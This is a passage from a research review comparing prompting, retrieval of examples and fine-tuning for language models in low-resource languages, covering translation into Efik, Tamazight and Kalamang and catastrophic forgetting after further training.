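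This supports the finding that translation aids can help with an unknown language, and extends it to a much stronger model. But the cipher only rearranges familiar letters, so it does not test an unfamiliar script. Bafna and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-5.1 or any other model, and list fine-tuning as a question for future work.

Larger models can still do very badly in some languages. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, prompted models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on the topic test in 44 languages. Most scores were good, but Ministral 3 had an F1 of only about 20 in Amharic. The team also measured how similar each model's internal representations of a sentence and its English translation were. Languages with more similar representations tended to score higher, with correlations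 of roughly 0.7 to 0.97. These correlations are the best from 27 versions of the measure, and the highest, for Ministral 3, may be largely due to its very low Amharic score.

Santali was still difficult for the leading models of late 2025. On *IndicParam* (2025), a benchmark for low-resource languages of India, no model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, scored above 53% in Santali or in Bodo, a language of north-east India. Newer models may do better. To test whether fine-tuning still fails at this level, researchers would need to train a large open model on labelled Santali sentences and compare it with the same model given a translation aid.

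## Which method gives better translation into low-resource languages?

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning is reliably better for translating into low-resource languages. In the most direct test, from English into the Nigerian language Efik, a prompt with 25 well-chosen examples slightly outperformed fine-tuning on about 1,000. Fine-tuning did better in some other languages, and using both often works best.

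### From no examples to 1,000

*An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested ten languages that FLORES+ had recently added or improved. Four are from southern Nigeria (Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro). The others are Sudanese Arabic, Emakhuwa, Ladin, Mauritian Creole, Tamazight and Quechua. The team gave four models between 0 and 1,000 example translations from a pool of 1,012, and tested the models on 997 other sentences.

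The table gives chrF++ scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four, translating from English with randomly chosen examples.

| Target language | No examples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight | 2.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Ladin | 38.9 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 36.0 |
| Efik | 31.3 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 |
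| Sudanese Arabic | 43.9 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

Across the ten languages, 1,000 examples added between 3.7 and 35.6 points. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 100 to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 10 to 100. Translation into English improved much less, and from some languages it was better with 250 or 500 examples than with 1,000.

Gemini's score for translation into Tamazight, a Berber language of Morocco, rose by almost 25 points with a single example. Lu and colleagues found that Gemini had been writing valid Tamazight in Latin letters, while the reference translations were in the Tifinagh script. The example made it switch scripts. This is among the clearest cases of latent ability in the translation studies, since Gemini could not have learned Tamazight from one sentence. An instruction to write in Tifinagh might have worked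 just as well.

Oro already uses Latin letters, and most of its gain came from examples after the first. Lu's team hypothesize that Gemini was learning Oro words, spelling and sentence structure from the prompt. If they are right, the examples mostly taught Gemini Oro rather than revealing an ability it already had.

Models differ in how well they use very long prompts. Llama 3.3's score in Efik fell from 28.4 with 250 retrieved examples to 23.8 with 1,000. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) used prompts of up to a million tokens for Javanese and Sundanese. According to Lu's team, its results got worse with more examples, but the paper tested only smaller models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Ademtew and Birbo report in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that going from few to many examples improved both translation and sentiment classification in Amharic.

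### Why 50 chosen examples match 250 random ones

Most of the 1,012 sentences are no help with any particular test sentence. Lu and colleagues therefore also chose examples with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with a query. In a common version, the score of a pool sentence d for a test sentence q is:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(w, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)]

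The sum runs over the words w in the test sentence. f(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in the pool sentence, |d| is that sentence's length and L is the average length. The constants k₁ and b limit the credit for repeated words and for long sentences. IDF(w) gives more weight to rare words:

IDF(w) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

N is the number of sentences in the pool, and n is the number that contain w. If 700 of the 1,012 sentences contain "the" and two contain "valve", "the" gets a weight of 0.37 and "valve" gets 6.0. For a test sentence about valves, the search will therefore retrieve the two examples that show how to translate "valve". The search uses only the English side, so it works for any target language.

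| Examples in the prompt | Chosen by BM25 | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.7 | 34.4 |
| 50 | 40.3 | 37.5 |
| 250 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

On Gemini's average scores over the ten languages, 50 retrieved examples did as well as 250 random ones, and 250 retrieved examples came within half a point of 1,000 random ones. Probability explains much of this. If only one sentence in the pool contains a word the model needs, 50 random examples have a 5% chance of including that sentence and 250 have a 25% chance, but BM25 will usually rank it near the top.

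The two methods were bound to converge at 1,000 examples, because both put nearly the whole pool in the prompt. Even so, GPT-4.1's scores in Sudanese Arabic differed by 2.6 points between two such prompts, so a difference of a point or two in a single language may mean very little.

Many low-resource languages have a Bible translation but no pool of general translated text. Bible verses worked almost as well as the Wikipedia-style pool in Efik (35.4 against 35.9 with 1,000 examples) but much worse in Oro (25.3 against 43.2). In Quechua, the score was slightly lower with 1,000 verses than with no examples.

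### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model in Efik

Lu's team also used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They trained one version on all 1,012 sentence pairs and another on 250 of them. They then tested the original model and both fine-tuned versions with different numbers of retrieved examples in the prompt.

| Gemma 3, English to Efik | No examples | 5 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
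|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuned on 250 pairs | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,012 pairs | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.1 |

With 25 examples in the prompt, the original model gained 8.6 points. BM25 picked the examples separately for each test sentence, choosing ones that shared words with it, so the prompt also worked as a small dictionary. The gain is therefore a poor measure of how much Efik vocabulary Gemma already had, even though 25 sentences are far too few to teach a language.

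Random examples are a fairer test because they contain fewer of the words the model needs. For example, Gemini's score in Efik rose by 3.1 points with 25 retrieved examples but only by about 1.5 with 25 random ones. So roughly half of the gain depended on having relevant examples, and probably came from vocabulary in the prompt. The rest could come from latent ability, or from more general things the model learned from the examples.

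Fine-tuning on all 1,012 pairs brought Gemma to 27.3 with no examples in the prompt, a gain of 7.5 points. The first 250 pairs accounted for 4.3 of those points and the other 762 for 3.2. Training may have first revealed Efik the model already knew and then taught it more, but ordinary learning with diminishing returns would produce the same pattern.

Adding 250 examples to the prompt raised the fully fine-tuned model's score from 27.3 to 30.1. The model had already trained on all of these examples, so LoRA had evidently failed to store some of their useful information, or to make it available when the model needed it. The original Gemma scored 29.3 with the same prompt, so fine-tuning added only 0.8 points once the examples were in the prompt. The two methods seem to have given the model mostly the same things. If they had given it entirely different things, their separate gains of 7.5 and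 9.5 points might have added up to a score of about 37.

The results in Ibibio, a related language, were similar. Gemma scored 18.5 without examples or fine-tuning, 26.5 with 25 retrieved examples, 26.4 after fine-tuning, and 28.5 with fine-tuning and 250 examples.

As in Li and colleagues' topic test, the search needs the whole pool, so prompting avoids the training, but someone still has to translate 1,012 sentences. Prompting also works with closed models such as Gemini, which scored 31.3 in Efik with no examples, higher than any version of Gemma. With 250 examples in each prompt, translating the 997 test sentences with Gemini cost about $2 to $3 in most languages with Latin script and up to $12 in Tifinagh. Lu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without examples only to people who will reuse the model a lot and can accept mediocre translations.

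### When fine-tuning does better

Meta has made a similar comparison on a model built for translation. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 further on text and translations in more than 1,600 languages. They then used extra data to try to improve it on 20 of the languages that were hardest for the model, either by fine-tuning or by putting retrieved translations in the prompt.

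| Method | From English into the 20 languages | From the 20 languages into English |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| Retrieved examples | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Both | 29.3 | 36.7 |

Fine-tuning was better for translating into the low-resource languages, while retrieved examples were better for translating out of them. This may be because a model translating into English can already write English well and mainly needs the meanings of unfamiliar words, which similar examples supply. To write the low-resource language, it also has to get spelling, word endings and word order right, which may take training on many sentences.

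The Efik results do not fit this pattern, because retrieved examples did at least as well as fine-tuning even when translating into Efik. Differences between the models could explain this. Gemma has 27 billion parameters, while Meta's models have at most 8 billion and may be worse at using examples. Meta's model had also already been trained to translate many languages.

Smaller studies give erratic results. In *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026) translated English into Konkani, a language of western India, and Tunisian Arabic. They also tried adding a *pivot*, a translation of the test sentence into a related language with more data (Marathi for Konkani, Modern Standard Arabic for Tunisian Arabic). They fine-tuned two models, Hermes (8 billion parameters) and Tower (7 billion), with LoRA on about 900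 sentences per language. The fine-tuned models had no examples in the prompt. Without fine-tuning, the prompts had up to five, and the table gives the best prompted score in each case, which slightly favours prompting.

| Model and target language | Best prompt | Best prompt with pivot | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Konkani | 29.6 | 30.3 | 36.6 | 40.2 |
| Tower, Konkani | 21.3 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 31.9 |
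| Hermes, Tunisian Arabic | 24.3 | 24.3 | 18.1 | 21.9 |
| Tower, Tunisian Arabic | 20.7 | 20.6 | 14.8 | 19.2 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped Hermes in Konkani, but fine-tuning without a pivot did worse than the best prompt in the other three cases. Combining methods was just as unpredictable. Adding examples to the fine-tuned Hermes lowered its Konkani score from 36.6 to 31.5, but adding them alongside the pivot in Tunisian Arabic raised the score from 21.9 to 36.0, the highest in that language by a wide margin.

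These results are tentative. The tests used only about 200 sentences in Konkani and 100 in Tunisian Arabic, and Ramasethu and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as limited, with little tuning of the settings. They found no significant benefit from the pivot in the prompted models, but the differences in that significance test do not match their main results. With one example, the pivot raised Hermes's Konkani score by 6.7 points in the main results and lowered it by 0.9 in the significance test. The pivots were ready-made translations from the dataset, and in practice someone would have to produce them.

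With even less data, fine-tuning may not be worth trying. *A Komi-Yazva-Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (Parshakov, 2026) presents 457 sentence pairs, taken from a 1961 monograph, for Komi-Yazva, an endangered language of Russia's Perm region. Parshakov considers this too little data to train a conventional translation system from scratch, and tests only prompting. Ten models translated Komi-Yazva sentences into Russian with zero, four or eight retrieved examples, none from the same story as the test sentence.

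The average score on chrF, a version of chrF++ that counts only characters, was 19.7 with no examples, 31.6 with four and 33.0 with eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 45.0 and gained 7 points from eight examples, while GPT-5.4 started at 16.4 and gained 17. Gemini had probably already learned more of the language, or of its better-documented relatives, in training. Parshakov reviewed earlier research and concluded that prompting with retrieved examples or a dictionary is better with a few hundred sentence pairs or fewer, and that fine-tuning is often better with a few thousand. The Efik and Konkani studies used about 1,000 pairs each, which is between those ranges and may be one reason they disagree.

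### Can a model learn a language from a grammar book?

More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar book, but far fewer have thousands of translated sentences. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues reported that language models could translate Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, when the prompt included a grammar book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues point out that the models should not have been trained on Kalamang, because it has about 200 speakers and its first grammar came out in 2022.

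A grammar book contains both explanations and example sentences with translations, and the original study did not separate the two. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, split the book and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| What the prompt contains | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
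| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Retrieved examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The translated examples did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The book was 3.6 points better for translation into Kalamang, possibly because its explanations helped. But this gap shrank to 0.7 points when the team gave Gemini the example sentences in a cleaner format, with a word-by-word analysis of each. A prompt of about 800 words, with examples that matched words in the test sentence, beat the whole book by 4.5 points for translation into Kalamang.

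The explanations alone still doubled Gemini's score, but this too may have little to do with grammar, because they mention many Kalamang words and their meanings. Aycock and colleagues compared each prompt's score with the share of the test vocabulary it contained, and found that scores rose roughly linearly with that share in both translation directions. The explanations gave no significant benefit beyond the words they contained, though the test had only 100 sentences and could have missed a small one.

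Grammar books also did little to improve translation in two languages that Gemini had probably seen in training. In Guarani, the whole book lowered the model's score from 26.6 to 22.2, while retrieved examples raised it to 29.2. In Nepali, neither made much difference.

Models can use grammatical information when the task depends on it. Aycock's team asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words in the wrong order. It did best with the translated examples and a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order, scoring up to 3 percentage points higher than with the examples alone.

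Fine-tuning on the book's examples was competitive too. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the translation system NLLB on about 1,200 of them. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book and well above Gemini's 26.6 with the same examples in its prompt. Into English, Gemini led by 33.1 to 28.6. But when the team fine-tuned Gemini itself, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than it did with the same examples in its prompt. NLLB's success therefore depended partly on the model, and isn't evidence that Gemini translates better with fine-tuning than with prompting.

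Dictionaries help most when the prompt has little else in it. A list of about 3,800 Kalamang words raised Gemini's score for translation into Kalamang from 11.0 to 29.1. In Lu and colleagues' study, adding a dictionary to 25 retrieved examples raised GPT-4.1's Efik score by about half a point and lowered Gemini's by about the same amount. Both models did better with 50 examples and no dictionary. The available Efik dictionary was limited, and the examples probably already contained many of the useful words. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* compared the same kinds of help for Manchu, disguising the language so that models could not use what they already knew. According to Parshakov's summary, dictionaries and similar examples both helped strongly.

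### Why writing a language is harder than understanding it

A model can understand a language fairly well and still be unable to write it. When reading, it can guess an unknown word from context or from a similar word in a related language, but when writing, it has to produce the right word with the right spelling and ending. A low score for translation into Efik therefore does not show that the model cannot read Efik.

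*Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) found that, even after fine-tuning, translation into English scored much higher than translation into Kokborok, a language of north-east India. Its best system scored 38.6 into English and 15.3 into Kokborok on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap in words and short phrases with a reference translation. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because BLEU scores are not really comparable between target languages. In a language with many word endings, a translation can miss an exact match in more ways.

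Human ratings avoid that problem. Alastruey and colleagues asked people to rate translations from 1 to 5. The strongest existing systems averaged 2.7 when translating from low-resource languages into better-resourced ones, but only 1.6 in the opposite direction. Meta's own model scored 3.3 and 3.0, a much smaller gap. The comparison is only approximate because the two directions covered different languages, but it suggests that translating into low-resource languages is harder and that training on more text can reduce the difficulty.

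*Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026), a study of six varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, offers possible reasons for the gap. Knowledge of related languages may help more with understanding than with writing. Low-resource languages may also be less standardised, which makes it unclear which variety the model should write. According to the study, this is especially important for Romansh, where some recent Gemini models are still strongly biased towards the varieties with more data.

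The third reason is that tokenisers often split text in low-resource languages into more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, it has an 82% chance of writing a 20-token sentence without error, but only a 55% chance if the same sentence takes 60 tokens. Shorter tokens may be easier to predict, so the real difference could be smaller.

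### When a better score is not a better translation

Lu and colleagues asked a native speaker of Oro to rate Gemini's translations of one sentence, about oil escaping through open valves, on a scale from 0 to 100. The translations made with one and ten examples got zero. The speaker found the translation adequate only with 100 or more examples. Yet Gemini's average chrF++ score in Oro had already risen from 13.6 to 24.8 with ten random examples. One sentence is weak evidence, but the team saw a similar pattern in Ibibio.

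The translation made with one example looks fluent, but it is largely in Igbo, a much more widely spoken Nigerian language. Alastruey and colleagues found that all the models they tested tended to write in the wrong language, so they used an automatic language detector to lower the scores of such translations. They did not apply this correction to chrF++, so a translation in the wrong language can still earn some points on that metric. They also warn that none of their automatic metrics can properly measure grammar or fluency in the rarer languages.

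Ramasethu and colleagues worry about the opposite error, a good translation that scores badly. Their example is a Konkani sentence about a popular potato dish from the Indian state of Maharashtra, for which the model's translation got a BLEU score of zero. But the low score seems deserved, because the translation mixes Marathi with Hindi and ends by mentioning medicines from Maharashtra.

Whether more examples seem to help can also depend on the measure. In Komi-Yazva, going from four examples to eight slightly raised the average chrF score, but it also raised the *translation edit rate*, the number of corrections needed per 100 words of the reference, from 85 to 96. With eight examples, DeepSeek V3.1's translations needed 221 corrections per 100 words, which is possible only if they were much too long. Their chrF score was only slightly lower than with four examples.

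## Why does further training sometimes lower scores?

Training a model on more text in a low-resource language can lower its scores because the new training overwrites what the model had already learned. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. A model can lose the ability to follow the pattern of a prompt, so it may predict the language better after training and still do worse on a few-shot test.

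The clearest drops in scores come from language-adaptive training, which uses general text or translated instructions. Task fine-tuning is less likely to lower scores because its training examples show the model the answer format the test requires.

### One prompt against three kinds of training

Toukmaji and Flanigan used over 4,100 GPU hours to compare few-shot prompting and translate-test with three kinds of language-adaptive training. They tested three base models trained mostly on English: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), MPT-7B and Phi-2. The seven task types included finding names, school-level maths and summarising news. Most prompts had room for only one worked example, but those for *inference* (judging whether one sentence follows from another) had three, one for each possible answer.

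The table gives Llama 2's scores in Hausa, out of 100. The summary score, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a summary written by a person.

| Method | Summaries | Finding names | Maths | Inference | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 15.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 33.6 | 19.5 |
| Translate-test | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 35.1 | 22.5 |
| Training on Hausa text | 7.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 32.9 | 15.7 |
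| The same, with a new vocabulary | 1.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 18.4 | 7.3 |
| Training on translated instructions | 1.6 | 0 | 1.5 | – | 0.7 |

Methods without training got the best score in every column and in nearly all the other comparisons, but even these scores were very low. Guessing would score 33.3 on inference and 25 on the exam questions, so the prompted Llama 2 showed no ability on either test. It beat the trained versions largely because it reliably gave a guess.

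None of these models trained on labelled examples of the tasks, so the result is no evidence against task fine-tuning.

Toukmaji and Flanigan found no overall trend in whether prompting or translate-test did better, but in the three African languages the results differed by task. Prompting was better at finding names in all nine combinations of model and language, while translate-test was better at maths in eight of them. Phi-2's maths score in Luganda rose from 2.1% with prompting to 5.9% with translate-test. A number is easy to translate correctly, but a list of names has to keep its spelling and brackets through two translations.

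Whether translation helps also depends on how well the model already reads the language. Translating customer requests into English helped GPT-3.5 detect intents in Amharic, but Razumovskaia and colleagues found that it lowered the model's F1 score in Spanish from 58 to 48. GPT-3.5 already understood Spanish well, so the translation probably lost more than it added.

### Knowing an answer and giving it in the right form

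A trained model might score badly because it can't do the task, or because it no longer gives its answers in the required form. To distinguish these causes, Toukmaji and Flanigan defined *valid output recall* (VOR), the share of a model's outputs that use the allowed labels. If the labels are 0, 1 and 2, an output of "1" counts as valid even when the right answer is 2, but "the weather" does not.

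Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions, but only half of its outputs are in the allowed form. If the form has nothing to do with whether it knows the answer, it will get 35 right:

score = VOR × accuracy among valid answers = 0.5 × 70% = 35%

Someone who saw only the 35% might think the model had lost half its knowledge. Dividing by the VOR recovers the true figure of 70%, but only if the invalid outputs are spread evenly across the questions the model knows and those it doesn't. The uncorrected score would be 50% if all 50 valid outputs were on questions the model knew, and 20% if they included all 30 it didn't know.

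The published averages for the three African languages allow the same division. "Trained" here means trained on text in the target language, with the original vocabulary.

| Test | Chance level | Prompted: score | Prompted: VOR | Prompted: right when valid | Trained: score | Trained: VOR | Trained: right when valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 33% | 29.0% | 86.8% | 33% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 34% |
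| Exam questions | 25% | 20.6% | 97.0% | 21% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 26% |
| Maths | near 0% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 2% | 0.3% | 16.8% | 2% |

When the trained models gave a valid answer, they were right about as often as the original models, so the increase in invalid answers is enough to explain the whole drop on these three tests. This is weak evidence that training preserved what the models knew, because the original models scored close to chance and so had almost no knowledge of the answers to lose.

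The VOR figures have at least one error. For translate-test on two Burmese tasks, the paper lists a VOR of zero alongside accuracies of up to 39%, which is impossible if an answer must be a valid label to count as correct.

Toukmaji and Flanigan also measured *perplexity*, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Training on target-language text raised the average perplexity of the exam questions from 36 to 81, and of the name-finding prompts from 16 to 218. The researchers concluded that the models had lost the ability to follow a prompt and some of their command of the language itself.

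Hausa news is an exception. The same kind of training made the models much better at predicting Hausa news text, cutting perplexity from 84 to 12, yet summary scores fell by about half in all three models. Every summary counts as valid, so VOR can't explain this drop. The models had become worse at doing what the prompt asked with the text.

### Was it the recipe, the data or the models?

The training text seems to have mattered a great deal. Toukmaji and Flanigan used web pages for Hausa, Burmese and Thai. They had no such collection for Kinyarwanda and Luganda, so they used text from CommonVoice, a dataset of volunteers reading sentences aloud. After training on it, all three models scored exactly zero on every task tested in those two languages, whether or not they had a new vocabulary. In Hausa, by contrast, Llama 2 stayed close to its original score on inference.

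The Luganda runs used far less computation than the Hausa ones, so a shortage of data might explain their failure. But the Kinyarwanda runs that kept the original vocabulary used nearly as much as the matching Hausa ones and also ended at zero. Scores may fall because a model trained on isolated sentences stops treating a long prompt as a single connected text.

The training settings may also have lowered the scores. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.0003, taken from the original training of Llama 2. But their GPU could hold only one passage of text at a time, or two when training on instructions, while the original training averaged each step over far more text. With so little text per step, a large learning rate can move the weights a long way in a direction that suits only one passage.

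Training on translated instructions had the strangest result, raising the average perplexity of the exam questions to about 30 billion. A model that treated every token in its vocabulary as equally likely would have a perplexity in the tens of thousands. A few extreme cases may dominate the average, but bad translations alone are unlikely to make a model so much worse than uniform guessing. The dataset was also small, with 5,000 machine-translated examples, including those held back for validation. It seems more likely that the training process itself damaged the model than that the model learned this behavior from the translations.

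The age of the models probably contributed to the lower scores but doesn't fully explain them. *Few-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer for Prompting Large Language Models in Low-Resource Languages* (Toukmaji, 2023), an undergraduate thesis, tested the even older original LLaMA in the same three African languages. Prompting was best on average there too, but training on target-language text occasionally gave the best results.

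Newer models have kept their few-shot ability through this kind of training. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) studied how the training data mix and the choice of model affect training on African languages, and it reports results on the same inference test with five worked examples in the prompt. Each cell shows accuracy before and after training on text. The Llama 2 row comes from Toukmaji and Flanigan.

| Model | Hausa | Kinyarwanda | Luganda |
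|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6 → 32.9 | 33.6 → 0 | 33.4 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8 → 37.1 | 35.2 → 35.9 | 37.7 → 35.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.4 → 40.9 | 36.8 → 38.0 | 34.7 → 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.7 → 47.3 | 39.7 → 38.5 | 42.6 → 41.4 |

None of the newer models' scores collapsed, but none rose much. The largest improvements were in other languages. Gemma 3 12B gained about 4 points in Oromo and 3 in Yoruba but lost 4 in English. Both the models and the training differ from Toukmaji and Flanigan's, so we can't tell from the table which difference prevented the collapse.

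### Keeping some English in the training data

Toukmaji and Flanigan trained on the target language alone. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) tested the effect of including English in the training text. Perplexity in the target language fell along almost the same curve with or without English. But few-shot scores jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when English was included, whereas without it they dropped to nearly zero in the first few steps and never recovered.

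The researchers suggest a critical period at the start of training, when a sudden switch of language can destroy the model's ability to learn in context. The model can keep learning to predict text in the new language, but it has lost the ability that few-shot tests rely on.

A test called Copain measures whether a model can work out a rule from a few examples. One task might show the model "4, 9, 2 → 9" and a few similar lines, where the answer is always the largest number. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which training Llama 2 without English destroyed nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps, while mixing in English preserved over 94% of it. Poor knowledge of the new language can't explain the loss, because the test contains no words.

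After 1,000 steps of training without English, the weights had moved about 15 times as far from their starting values as in the mixed run. Using English in only the first 10% of training was enough to prevent the damage, which fits the idea of a critical period. Averaging the weights over time also prevented it. The survey reports that LoRA moved the weights even less but did worse on the tasks, so limiting how far the weights move is not enough to ensure good scores.

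This may well explain the lower scores in Toukmaji and Flanigan's study, which included the same Llama 2 among its models and used no English in training. But it can't be the only cause, because other researchers have trained models without English and raised their few-shot scores.

### Protecting what the model already knows

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, trained post-trained OLMo 2 models on ordinary text in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. They compared several ways of limiting the damage. Their own method, *Source-Shielded Updates*, first runs 500 English instruction examples through the model and gives every weight an importance score:

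importance of a weight = |weight| × strength of the signals that reach it

A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is often active. The method adds up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trains the rest on the new language.

These are average results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first two columns are in English and the last two in the five target languages.

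| Training | Following instructions | Maths | Translation into the language (chrF++) | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 79.6% | 20.1 | 33.4% |
| All weights | 45.6% | 60.8% | 30.7 | 39.3% |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 66.9% | 72.1% | 19.9 | 31.8% |
| Source-Shielded Updates | 66.9% | 75.2% | 31.0 | 40.3% |

Training all the weights improved performance in the target languages but badly damaged it in English. With AdaLoRA, models forgot much less but failed to learn the new languages. Source-Shielded Updates preserved most of the English ability and did at least as well as full training in the target languages. The gain in reading comprehension is real but modest, since guessing would score 25%.

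The amount of text doesn't explain why Toukmaji and Flanigan's models did so much worse. Those models were trained on up to 25 million tokens per language. Yamaguchi and colleagues normally used 200 million, but when they used only 20 million in a test in Igbo, training all the weights still raised reading comprehension from 30.1% to 34.1% and translation into Igbo from 23.0 to 30.9.

Forgetting can affect abilities that seem to have little to do with language. After all its weights were trained on Hausa text, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.8% of a set of coding problems, down from 44.5%. With shielding, it solved 39.0%.

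Further training can also make a model answer in the wrong language. When asked in English how to look after a wooden table, a version trained on Igbo with a random half of its weights frozen replied in a mixture of English and Igbo. Such an answer would fail a test that looks for a fixed English label, even if the advice was sound.

No single method of preventing forgetting is likely to suit every case. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on five language families and then moved parts of the model back towards their original weights. Restoring the middle layers recovered the most reading comprehension. The effect on translation varied with the language family and the direction of translation. They recommend testing layers in this way to find which ones to protect before choosing a method.

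### Text that is more fluent but no more useful

Some training causes no collapse but teaches the model little that tests can detect. Razumovskaia and colleagues trained Llama 2 on web text in Spanish, Turkish and Marathi using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at lower precision. Automatic measures showed that the model then answered in the right language more often and wrote more naturally, with the largest gains in Marathi.

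People then rated the model's Spanish answers from 1 to 3. Naturalness rose from 1.4 to 2.2, but usefulness rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. On inference, average accuracy went from 30.5% to 30.7%, still below the 33% expected from guessing. The model often failed to follow the task description or the answer format, both before and after training.

Covering more languages did not solve this. MaLA-500, a version of Llama 2 adapted to 534 languages, had F1 scores out of 100 of 1 in Amharic, 0 in Marathi and 3 in English on Razumovskaia and colleagues' intent test. The low English score suggests that the model struggled mainly with the task or the format, rather than with any one language.

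Tessema, Kedia and Chung (2024), in *UnifiedCrawl*, used both language-adaptive training and task fine-tuning on the same model, so the two can be compared. They collected about 600 megabytes of Amharic web text and used it to further train XGLM, a multilingual model with 4.5 billion parameters. They tested the model on answering questions about a passage, with ten worked examples in the prompt, and also fine-tuned both the original and adapted versions on about 1,600 labelled questions.

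| XGLM 4.5B | Perplexity on Amharic web text | Few-shot F1 | F1 after task fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.6 | 8.0 | 35.0 |
| Trained on Amharic text | 19.6 | 9.9 | 34.7 |

The extra Amharic text nearly halved the model's perplexity but added only 1.9 points to its few-shot score. Task fine-tuning added 27 points to the original model's score, and training on Amharic text beforehand did not change the result. This suggests that a shortage of general Amharic did not hold the few-shot score down. Much of the gain from task fine-tuning may have come from learning to pick out short answers from a passage, although 1,600 questions could also have taught the model some useful Amharic. Tessema and colleagues caution that the labelled dataset is small and comes from very few Wikipedia articles.

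A few-shot test can also miss real learning. The 564-million-parameter XGLM had never trained on Amharic. Its perplexity fell from about 15,000 to 106 after training on the new text, but its few-shot F1 stayed at zero. A difference in scores appeared only after task fine-tuning, with 2.9 for the adapted version and 0.6 for the original, both very low.

### What a failed training run can show about ability

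A low score after further training reflects the new weights, and the original model may have been much better. OLMo 2 could write code before it was trained on Hausa, so its poor coding score afterwards was not evidence that it had lacked the ability. Likewise, if a model does badly in Luganda after more training, researchers still need to test the original model before concluding anything about what it could do in the language.

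When fine-tuning fails in one language, the failure is more informative if the same method works in others. In Li and colleagues' topic test, the same fine-tuning worked well for Llama 3.2 in Urdu and failed in Santali, so the failure had something to do with how that model handles Santali. Toukmaji and Flanigan's training did badly in all five languages, so the results reveal more about the training than about any of the languages.

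Three simple checks would make failed runs easier to interpret. Testing the model in English before and after training would show whether training had damaged its general abilities. A wordless test like Copain would show whether it could still learn from a prompt. Reporting VOR beside accuracy would separate wrong answers from unusable ones. If all three checks showed no problem and the score was still at chance, poor knowledge of the language would be a more likely explanation, though a better training recipe might still raise the score.

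## How much ability do weak prompts hide?

Weak prompts can hide a good deal of a model's ability in a low-resource language, but they often hide even more of its ability in English. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini on the same inference questions with five different prompts. Its average score ranged from 43.6% to 54.2% in African languages and from 58.5% to 86.2% in English. The same prompt produced the best score in both and the largest gap between them, 32 points.

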